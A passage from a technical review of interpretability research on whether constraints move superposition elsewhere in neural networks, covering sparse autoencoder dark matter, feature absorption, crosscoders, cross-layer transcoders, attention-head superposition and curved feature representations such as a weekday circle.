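Monet and MoE-X divide only the feedforward layers, so their attention layers can represent features as before. Ye and colleagues' work shows indirectly that attention helps determine which experts process a token. They followed 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they appeared in Python type annotations, in times of day, or before lists or explanations. All these colons enter the network as the same vector, and the experts process each position separately, so only attention can bring in the surrounding text that distinguishes them.

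None of these studies measured whether attention layers represented more features as the experts became narrower. Testing this would also require looking for features spread over several heads, which a later section covers.

The residual stream is an even more obvious place for superposition to remain. Every expert reads from it and writes to it, and adding experts does not widen it. If each of Monet's 262,144 experts wrote its own feature to a stream of 2,048 dimensions, at most 2,048 of those features could be at right angles to one another. Even if each expert were monosemantic, their outputs could interfere in the stream, and the next router would receive the combined result as input.

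Ye and colleagues measured some of what the stream carries past the router, but they tested only for properties chosen in advance and did not examine whether the experts had displaced those properties. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses a better-suited tool, the crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared dictionary. Each dictionary entry can belong to both models or mainly to one. A crosscoder applied to the streams of a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with equal loss could show which features differ between them, but only among the features that the dictionary captures.

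## Measuring what sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

When a constraint makes one part of a network easier to read, training a dictionary of features on the other parts could show whether complexity has moved there. But no dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly, and researchers call the unexplained part dark matter. Features that moved might appear as new dictionary entries or only add to the dark matter, so researchers looking for them need to measure both.

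### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector $x$ in two steps. An encoder turns $x$ into a long list of mostly zero numbers $f_i(x)$. A decoder then uses these numbers as the strengths of learned directions $d_i$, which are the dictionary's entries:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

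Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

An autoencoder trained with a plain L1 penalty can lower the penalty just by shrinking its activations and lengthening their directions to compensate. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

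The L1 penalty also makes reconstructions too weak. Suppose one feature is present with strength $a$, and its dictionary entry has exactly the right direction and length 1. If the entry's activation is $f$, the loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder always underestimates the feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by replacing the penalty with a top-k limit on the number of active entries.

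Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder, a simple method, partly because a stronger one might recover features that the network cannot extract from its own activations. The autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as a feedforward layer. Its squared-error loss also avoids cross-entropy's bias toward ambiguous units.

### Unexplained variance and lost performance

The simplest measure of dark matter is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

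$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that always outputs the average activation. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 active entries per token on average and left at most 35% of the variance unexplained.

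FVU measures the size of the reconstruction error, not its effect on the network's output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10 and has no effect on the output. The second is 1 or −1, and the network uses it to predict which of two tokens comes next, giving the correct one a probability of 99.3%. A dictionary that reconstructs the first coordinate and always sets the second to zero has an FVU of $1/101$, or about 1%. But with this reconstruction, the network gives each token a probability of 50%, and its loss rises from 0.007 to 0.69. A dictionary that reconstructed only the second coordinate would have an FVU of 99% but leave the loss unchanged.

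Researchers therefore also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the network is running and measure the rise in its loss. They often compare this with the damage from replacing $x$ with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions get high scores. If a model's loss is normally 2, but 12 with the stream zeroed and 2.18 with the reconstruction, the score is 98.2%, because the reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10-point increase. The dictionary of 16 million entries that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4 also scored 98.2%, yet inserting it made GPT-4 only as good as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

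Both measures also depend on how large and how sparse the dictionary is. A dictionary with unlimited entries could store every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one with a single active entry, but it would explain nothing.

### What larger dictionaries fail to remove

Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found that a formula fitted their GPT-4 results much better when it included a constant error that would remain however many entries the dictionary had. With 128 active entries, this error is about 18% of the variance, though that figure is an extrapolation. They speculated that one cause might be unstructured noise in the activations.

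Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation, which divides the activation into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + n(x)$$

The linear error, $Bx$, is the part of the reconstruction error that a linear function of $x$ can predict, and the nonlinear error, $n(x)$, is the rest. A missing feature would contribute to the linear error. If its direction $d$ has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the reconstruction lacks exactly $(d \cdot x)\,d$, which is a linear function of $x$. By contrast, an entry that ignores its feature below a strength of 0.5 makes an error of 0.3 when the strength is 0.3 and none when it is 0.8, a pattern no linear function can reproduce.

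The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. Wider dictionaries had less linear error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same fraction of the activations' variance as width increased, as long as the number of active entries was fixed. In other layers, it fell somewhat with width. Allowing more active entries reduced the nonlinear error. Wider and narrower dictionaries reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

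Engels and colleagues concluded that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would learn. They trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. The entries learned from the nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable, though both differences are modest. Improving the encoder with a slower method of choosing the active entries reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

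The nonlinear error also affects the network's performance, since both parts of the error raised its loss roughly in proportion to their size. Features that lie on curves, which a later section covers, may be one source of this error. If a constraint pushed ordinary features into another layer, a wider dictionary there should gradually recover them. Extra width would help much less if the constraint pushed them into a format that dictionaries represent poorly, and the nonlinear error should then grow.

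### Errors that do more damage than noise

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with their dictionary reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, as measured by KL divergence. He called the reconstruction errors pathological because the dictionaries seemed to be systematically missing something the network used.

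One objection was that the random points were a poor comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers are more sensitive to those directions. If a network used mainly 10 of 1,000 dimensions, a completely random error would have only about 1% of its squared length in those 10. An error made of missing features would lie mostly within them, so it would do more damage than a random error of the same size, even if there were nothing unusual about it.

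Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment with a more realistic baseline. They generated artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the artificial error. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier used directions that partly subtracted the original activation, which is damaging in itself. With the new baseline, most of the gap disappeared. In layer 6, the reconstruction errors had almost the same effect as the artificial ones, though the match varied considerably between layers.

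This reply helps explain the errors, but they still do several times as much damage as random noise of the same size, because they lie in directions the network uses. Equal FVUs in two networks therefore don't imply equal losses of function.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, reproduced the gap in a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, where reconstructions had 3.0 times the effect of random noise. He added a component that predicted the error from combinations of active entries, which reduced the ratio to 2.1. Almost all of this improvement came from weighted sums of entries rather than products of them. Claflin thinks much larger dictionaries might learn some of these combinations. He used Gurnee's original baseline, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection still applies to the ratio of 3.0.

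Even a dictionary with the right entries might not capture how they occur together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from dictionary entries, matching some of the statistics and geometry of real ones. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stability.

### Feature absorption

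A dictionary can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still have misleading entries. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that sparsity can keep an entry from activating even when its concept is present. This happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose the two features have directions $p$ and $c$ of length 1, at right angles, and the word "short" produces the activation $p + c$. A dictionary with a separate entry for each feature needs both entries to reconstruct it, so the L1 penalty applies to a total activation of 2. If the entry for "short" points along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, it can reconstruct the word on its own with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The entry for "starts with S" then stays at zero for "short" but remains active for other S words. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second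 has a lower L1 penalty and, under a top-k limit, uses one active entry instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features and an autoencoder with four entries. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but learned the misleading solution when one feature occurred only alongside another.

They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One entry in an early layer seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where an entry for that word was active instead. The "short" entry pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the main S entry was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting the "short" entry strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but not after the researchers had removed the entry's "starts with S"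 component.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Widening a dictionary can therefore reduce dark matter while making the entries less reliable. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main entry does not activate at all and one other entry clearly takes over.

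A "deception" entry could respond to most examples of deception but not to one specific kind that had its own entry. The missed cases would be a serious problem for someone who wants to detect deception, and neither FVU nor the rise in loss would reveal them, because the reconstruction would still be accurate.

### High scores from poor dictionaries

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features to compare a dictionary with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Each autoencoder was given the right number of entries and level of sparsity.

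Four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mostly the most common features. Rare features contributed little to the variance, so missing them barely affected the score. This is a particular problem when looking for complexity that a constraint has moved elsewhere, because rare features are the best suited to superposition. A constraint could move thousands of them without much changing the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) anywhere.

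Korznikov and colleagues also fixed some parts of autoencoders at random values and trained the rest on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. These autoencoders scored nearly the same as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

One version was only partly random. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, so the direction could reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. The result means that the usual scores are poor at distinguishing a good dictionary from a much more restricted one. It doesn't show that ordinary dictionaries learn nothing, because the restricted dictionary can itself learn a good deal about the network.

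Training too briefly can cause a similar problem. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the reconstruction loss for a small arithmetic network levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but dictionaries trained from different random starting points kept becoming more similar for over a thousand passes. If researchers stopped training when the loss levelled off, differences between two networks' dictionaries could be mostly due to chance.

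### A protocol for constrained networks

These measures could be used to test for relocation. Researchers would first train several constrained and several ordinary networks on the same data. Because a constraint often worsens performance, they would need two kinds of ordinary network, some the same size as the constrained networks and others with the same loss.

They would then train dictionaries on the inputs and outputs of every attention and feedforward layer, using the same method and the same limits on active entries in both networks. For features spread over several layers, they would also need dictionaries that cover those layers together. The next section describes these dictionaries.

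It matters whether the dictionary comes before or after normalization. Suppose that a tenth of a layer's activation vectors have length 4 and hold features the dictionary captures. The rest have length 0.5 and hold features it misses. If the average activation is zero, the FVU is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^2}{0.1 \times 4^2 + 0.9 \times 0.5^2} \approx 12\%.$$

A normalization step that gives every vector the same length raises it to 90%. With SoLU, a dictionary trained only before the LayerNorm could therefore have missed most of what reached the next layer.

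The next step is to compare totals. Adding up the dark matter at every depth of the residual stream would count the same missing feature many times, because the stream carries it from layer to layer. A better total would be the rise in loss when all the reconstructions replace the originals at once:

$$R = L_{\text{all reconstructions}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

If the constrained layers had less dark matter but $R$ was no lower than in the ordinary networks, that would suggest the complexity had moved elsewhere. A lower $R$ at equal size and performance would be evidence that complexity had been removed. Measurements at single locations would still be needed to find where any displaced complexity had gone, and to tell the networks apart if inserting every reconstruction at once ruined both.

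A low $R$ would not be enough on its own. If a layer allows only eight active neurons, a dictionary that copies the neurons reconstructs it perfectly with eight entries, even if every neuron responds to several unrelated features. Researchers would also have to test what the entries mean, check for absorption, and compare the results with those from partly random dictionaries. They could plant known rare features in the training data to see whether the dictionaries find them.

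Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, carried out part of such a comparison. They calculated each entry's share $p_i$ of a dictionary's total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active entries give $F = 4$. In tests on several networks, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced $F$. Training on images altered to fool the network raised $F$ when the task was easy and the network was large, but lowered it when the task was hard or the network was small.

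This measure can be used to compare networks trained in different ways, but rare features barely affect it. If ten common entries share 99% of the activation equally and a thousand rare ones share the remaining 1%, $F$ is about 11. $F$ also leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

The closest existing study to the full protocol is *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in which each feedforward layer receives only a sum of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary, so the layer can't use anything the dictionary leaves out. They compared these built-in features with those that sparse autoencoders found in ordinary models with similar loss (within about 1%).

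The built-in features showed almost no absorption, and changing a model's answer on three standard tasks took fewer edits. However, automatic descriptions of the features were less accurate, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder. The larger constrained model needed 6.7 times as much text as the ordinary one to reach a similar loss, and Mack and colleagues estimate the total training cost at 8 to 14 times that of an ordinary model. The ordinary model saw much less text, so it may have learned fewer rare features, which complicates the comparison.

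The constraint does not apply to the attention layers, which still read the full residual stream. When the researchers also put bottlenecks before attention, the models reached a similar loss, but their features were harder to interpret. The main comparisons cover the built-in features and leave out the dark matter in the rest of the constrained model.

No published study appears to have matched constrained and unconstrained networks, fitted dictionaries at every location and compared the totals left unexplained. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons to reduce interference, but mentions sparse autoencoders only as something researchers could apply "in principle". The study of topographic vision transformers fitted an autoencoder to constrained and unconstrained networks, but their accuracies differed. The tests of single weights in sparse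 transformers measured how many weights had an explanation, not how much of the whole computation remained unexplained.

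## Features spread across layers and attention heads

A constraint on one layer restricts only that layer. If a feature is too hard for one layer to represent alone, the network can compute part of it there and part in another layer, and the residual stream adds the parts together. Someone inspecting the layers one at a time may see only ambiguous fragments. The same can happen with attention heads, whose outputs also add up in the stream.

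### Two layers that work as one

Leaving out attention and normalization, two consecutive feedforward layers $M_1$ and $M_2$ turn the stream $h$ into

$$h'' = h + M_1(h) + M_2\big(h + M_1(h)\big).$$

If the second layer reads none of the directions that the first one writes to, the last term is just $M_2(h)$. The two layers then add exactly what a single layer containing all their neurons would add, so it makes no difference which layer each neuron is in. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe such layers as "almost parallel branches". They think this arrangement, called cross-layer superposition, could be quite natural when a network has more layers than a computation has steps.

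Suppose a neuron in layer 5 fires for French and chess, and a neuron in layer 6 fires for French and base64. When either fires, it adds 1 to the residual stream along the same direction. The total is 2 for French and 1 for chess or base64, so a later neuron that subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU fires only for French.

Limits on neuron activity do little to prevent features from spreading across layers. If each layer can have eight active neurons, a feature can use 16 by spanning two layers. An L1 penalty neither encourages nor discourages spreading, because two neurons with activations of 0.5 incur the same penalty as one with an activation of 1, and they add just as much to the residual stream if they write in the same direction.

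In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe a related case in a real one-layer language model trained to have sparse activations. One neuron responded to "it" before "'s", to "and" before a slash, and to "many" or "some" before "of". No other active neuron distinguished these cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each by combining the neuron's output with the residual stream. Chen and Olah warn that a technique is counterproductive if it moves superposition out of a layer and into the layer's relationship with the residual stream.

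This is one of the most direct signs of relocation under a sparsity constraint, but it comes from a single neuron, with no matched ordinary model for comparison. It may also be an easy case, because the residual stream of a one-layer model still contains the current token. When Chen and Olah cut the residual stream, so that only the feedforward layer's output reached the end, performance fell severely. One neuron then fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", storing the two features nonlinearly.

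Most of the constraints covered so far do not prevent a feature from being spread across layers. SoLU, top-k limits, codebooks, topographic penalties, expert routing and parity bottlenecks all act within one layer at a time. L1 and distance penalties are summed over the whole network, but they apply to each neuron or connection separately, so the total does not depend directly on how many layers share a feature. Weight sparsity makes sharing harder, because every extra neuron needs its own connections. But each matrix has its own limit on nonzero weights, so when one layer has few connections to spare, part of a feature could still be computed in another.

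### Dictionaries that cover several layers

An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream after layer 6 could find the French feature in the example, because the contributions from layers 5 and 6 have already been added together. It would not show that both layers contributed. Autoencoders trained on each layer's separate output might miss the feature.

The crosscoder, mentioned earlier as a way to compare two models, can also read and reconstruct several layers of one model. If $a^l$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, the crosscoder computes one list of entries for all the layers and a separate reconstruction for each:

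$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E^l a^l + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^l = D^l f + b^l$$

Each entry $i$ has one activation $f_i$ but a different direction $d_i^l$ in every layer. Training minimizes the total reconstruction error plus a penalty of $f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^l\rVert$ for each entry.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders, one for each layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, although it took about twice as much compute to reach a given loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, so the residual stream was not just carrying them forward unchanged.

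A feature would grow gradually in this way if several layers built it together, but also, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, if one layer produced it and the next amplified it. The lower loss is also weak evidence that layers build features together, because a feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers needs ten entries in separate dictionaries but only one in a crosscoder.

A crosscoder's entries can also look more spread out across layers than they are. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. The average entry was spread over more than seven layers, judging by the lengths of its directions. The researchers then set the crosscoder's input from one layer at a time to zero and measured how much each entry's activation changed. By this test, the average entry depended on only about two layers.

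A modified crosscoder randomly hides layers during training, so an entry that relies on a single layer often fails. Together with a restriction on how directions can vary between layers, this roughly doubled the number of layers an entry depended on and cut reconstruction error by 25–50%. The lower error suggests that layers share structure that ordinary crosscoders miss. The increase in the number of layers is weaker evidence, because the training method favors entries that depend on more layers.

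Other dictionaries describe computation instead of stored activations. A transcoder, as Barez and colleagues explain, predicts a component's output from its input through a sparse list of features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry reads the stream before one feedforward layer and helps to predict the output of that layer and all later ones. If $f^k$ holds the entries that read at layer $k$, the predicted output of layer $l$ is

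$$\hat m^l = \sum_{k \le l} D^{k \to l} f^k + b^l.$$

A single entry at layer 5 could therefore represent everything that layers 5 and 6 contribute to French. Researchers use these entries to draw attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features and the edges show how strongly one feature influences another.

### How heads can share a behaviour

Suppose two attention heads attend to the same earlier token, which is either "Mary" or "Paris". The model should raise the score of "she" if the token is "Mary" and the score of "there" if it is "Paris". Each pair of numbers in the table gives the change in the score of "she", then the change in the score of "there".

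| Earlier token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| "Paris" | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

The sums are clean, but each head on its own is hard to interpret. Head 1 does the same thing in both cases, and head 2 always lowers one score while raising the other. Two heads can handle two behaviours without superposition, however, because we could give each head one behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the term "attention head superposition" only for layers that spread more computations across their heads than they have heads.

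A head can also have several unrelated functions without sharing any of them with other heads. It can write different behaviours in different directions, whereas a feedforward neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other information to tell apart a neuron's two meanings. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776, linked the pieces of long words, and linked each newline to an earlier one. They have not determined whether it shares these functions with other heads.

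Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Conerly built a toy model in which attention heads share behaviours. They defined five artificial attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern and its own rule for what to copy, and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce the combined output. The model fitted the five behaviours into the two heads in a geometric arrangement much like those in the original toy models of superposition, but generally only when the copying rules were sparse. The experiment supplied the five attention patterns ready-made, so it does not show that a transformer would learn to produce the mixed patterns itself.

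Another design used skip-trigrams, rules that predict the next token from the current token and one earlier token. One head wrote a prediction, and a second head cancelled it when the earlier token was wrong. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* recounts the objection that this is a division of labour rather than superposition, because each head has a clear task. It argues that the stronger pressure for heads to share comes from patterns that depend nonlinearly on several earlier tokens.

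*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent processes. Correct prediction requires a separate update for each process, and the networks represented the processes orthogonally in the residual stream. However, the attention heads did not always divide the work by process. Some specialized in one process, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. The task determines only the sum of the heads' contributions, so training can divide that sum among the heads in many ways.

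### Shared heads in language models

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features spread across attention heads in an 18-layer language model. They trained one dictionary whose entries could each move information through any weighted combination of a layer's heads, and another whose entries could each use only one head. The restricted dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active entries to reach the same error, and its entries were harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues took these results as moderate evidence of superposition across heads.

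Jermyn and colleagues also trained one dictionary on the combined information that heads carried in layers 4 and 10. It needed about half as many active entries as two separate dictionaries. They consider this significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. But as with the crosscoder, the reduction could also occur if both layers carried the same features.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a direct test of this sharing. Its method splits the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts that can extend over several heads. In one layer, one head was the obvious "previous token head", with about 60% of its attention on the token just before. But when the researchers removed one part of the query weights, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. The heads may share this behaviour because each can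 carry only a limited amount of information, and they mostly read different information from the residual stream. The same part of the query weights also helped several heads find earlier punctuation and line breaks, so these heads contributed to more than one behaviour.

This shows that heads share work, but not that they implement more behaviours than there are heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of attention-head superposition in a real large language model. They would like to see, for example, a feature hidden in the weak activations of many heads that each seem interpretable when strongly active. This would be the attention version of the problem with SoLU.

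Even without superposition, the contributions of many heads can be hard to follow. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain where heads attend. A head's attention score, before the softmax, depends on the stream at two positions. If the features at the current position have strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and those at the earlier position have strengths $b_j$ and directions $v_j$, the score is

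$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; u_i^\top W v_j,$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. The matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. With 100 active features at each position, this sum has 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of tokens.

The number of routes is also a problem. If each layer has 20 heads and information can pass through one of them or skip them all, there are about four million routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed a dictionary at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. Several heads can still contribute to an edge, but a person can now read the list of their contributions.

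The researchers tested the method on a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers held the other heads' attention fixed, so the researchers suspect that later heads compensate for disabled ones.

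Sometimes a feature's effect depended on which attention heads carried it. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow or red, similar features on "banana" led to "plausible property" for yellow and "discordant statement" for red, because different heads carried them. A list of features at each position would not explain the difference. Kamath and colleagues call their account of matching names a "dramatic oversimplification", because many other pairs of features contribute. In a multiple-choice question, they could not trace how the model recognized the correct answer, because unexplained activations obscured the inputs from other tokens.

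### Shallow explanations of deep circuits

Dictionaries that cover several layers can also give a false picture of how a network computes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that this can happen even within one layer. He trained transcoders on a layer that calculates the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. When a single repeated input with three coordinates equal to 1 made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an entry for that input. The layer has no mechanism specific to that input, but the entry lets the transcoder reproduce three outputs with one active entry instead of three.

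A set of ordinary transcoders has to match the network one layer at a time, which limits how far its method can differ from the network's. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after each step. A cross-layer transcoder must also match every layer's output, but it can produce a later layer's output from an early layer without using the steps between.

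*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, demonstrated this shortcut in a network with weights set by hand. The network receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & k &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

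The sum $e+f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 otherwise, and $g+k$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+k-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer entries was ever active. Its first-layer entries worked as a lookup table, with one entry for each of the four inputs that give a positive answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer did recover the second step.

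It is easy to see that a one-step solution exists. The final answer also equals

$$\sum_{s,t\,=\,\pm 1} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big),$$

which has four terms and no intermediate results. The two formulas agree not only on the 16 inputs but for all values between −1 and 1, so testing the outputs in that range cannot distinguish them. An intervention can. If $a$ equals $b$ while $c$ and $d$ differ, and we set $e$ to 1 by hand, the real network changes its answer. The one-step formula does not, because it never uses $e$.

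The lookup table grows quickly with more pairs. Checking that all of ten pairs differ takes 21 neurons in two steps, but 1,024 in one step. A large dictionary could still favour the lookup table, because a sparsity penalty depends on how many entries are active, not on how many exist. When all ten pairs differ, the two-step solution has 11 active neurons and the one-step solution has one.

The usual penalty for cross-layer transcoders strengthens this preference because it treats an entry's directions in all layers as one long vector. If an entry writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, the penalty uses a length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas the lengths for four separate entries would add up to 4. The penalty in the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues sums the lengths across layers, which removes this reduction, but activating one entry in place of several can still lower the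 penalty.

A cross-layer transcoder could hide computation that happens in sequence. A search, for example, has to generate options before it can evaluate them, so its intermediate results are among the main things an inspector would look for. The transcoder could replace them with direct links from inputs to answers, making the network look as if it had memorized answers that it had actually worked out. The lack of a chain of steps in a graph built from the transcoder is therefore poor evidence that the network has none.

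The evidence that this happens in language models is still preliminary. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had over three times as many active entries in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave different explanations of how the model continues a common software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer transcoders found a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence, and suppressing it made the model predict "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no such feature and suggested that the model had simply memorized the text. The intervention supports the single-layer account, but nobody knows the model's full circuit, so some memorization could still be involved.

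## Curved and other nonlinear representations

Sparse dictionaries describe activations as sums of single directions. This suits properties that vary in degree, such as "this text is French", better than properties with many related values, such as the day of the week, because Tuesday is not a stronger version of Monday.

Networks often arrange such values along a curve or surface, with similar values close together. Researchers call this arrangement a feature manifold, after the mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

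### Why one direction cannot hold a circle

Suppose that a network spaces the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday as day 0 and day $k$ at the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big).$$

Measuring along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction slightly would separate these pairs, but the readings still wouldn't follow the order of the week. On a continuous circle, almost every reading would match two different points. A second measurement at right angles to the first removes the ambiguity, so reading the day takes two dimensions.

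The circle makes some calculations easy. A single matrix can compute "two days later" by rotating 103 degrees, and the same rotation takes Sunday to Tuesday without a special rule for the end of the week.

A sparse autoencoder could cover the circle with three entries 120 degrees apart, but not with two, because activations cannot be negative. Tuesday would then need two active entries, with activations that add up to 1.98, whereas an entry pointing straight at Tuesday could reconstruct it with an activation of 1. The L1 penalty therefore favours seven entries, one for each day. They would look like seven separate features, and only the angles between them would reveal the circle.

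*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this tiling. The alternative is capture, where a small, fixed group of entries reconstructs the whole shape. On artificial data made from known shapes, capture worked best with about four active entries and worse with more or fewer. In language models, the dictionaries mixed tiling and capture. Some entries covered narrow ranges of values, and several often covered the same range.

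When a dictionary divides a curve among several entries, changing a single entry can push an activation off the curve instead of moving it along the curve. Two dictionaries could also divide the same curve at different places, so their accounts of the network's features would appear to conflict even if both were accurate.

### Finding and testing the weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones, they defined a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that do not occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, are roughly independent, so a feature made of the two would be reducible. The two coordinates of a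 circle depend on each other, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero.

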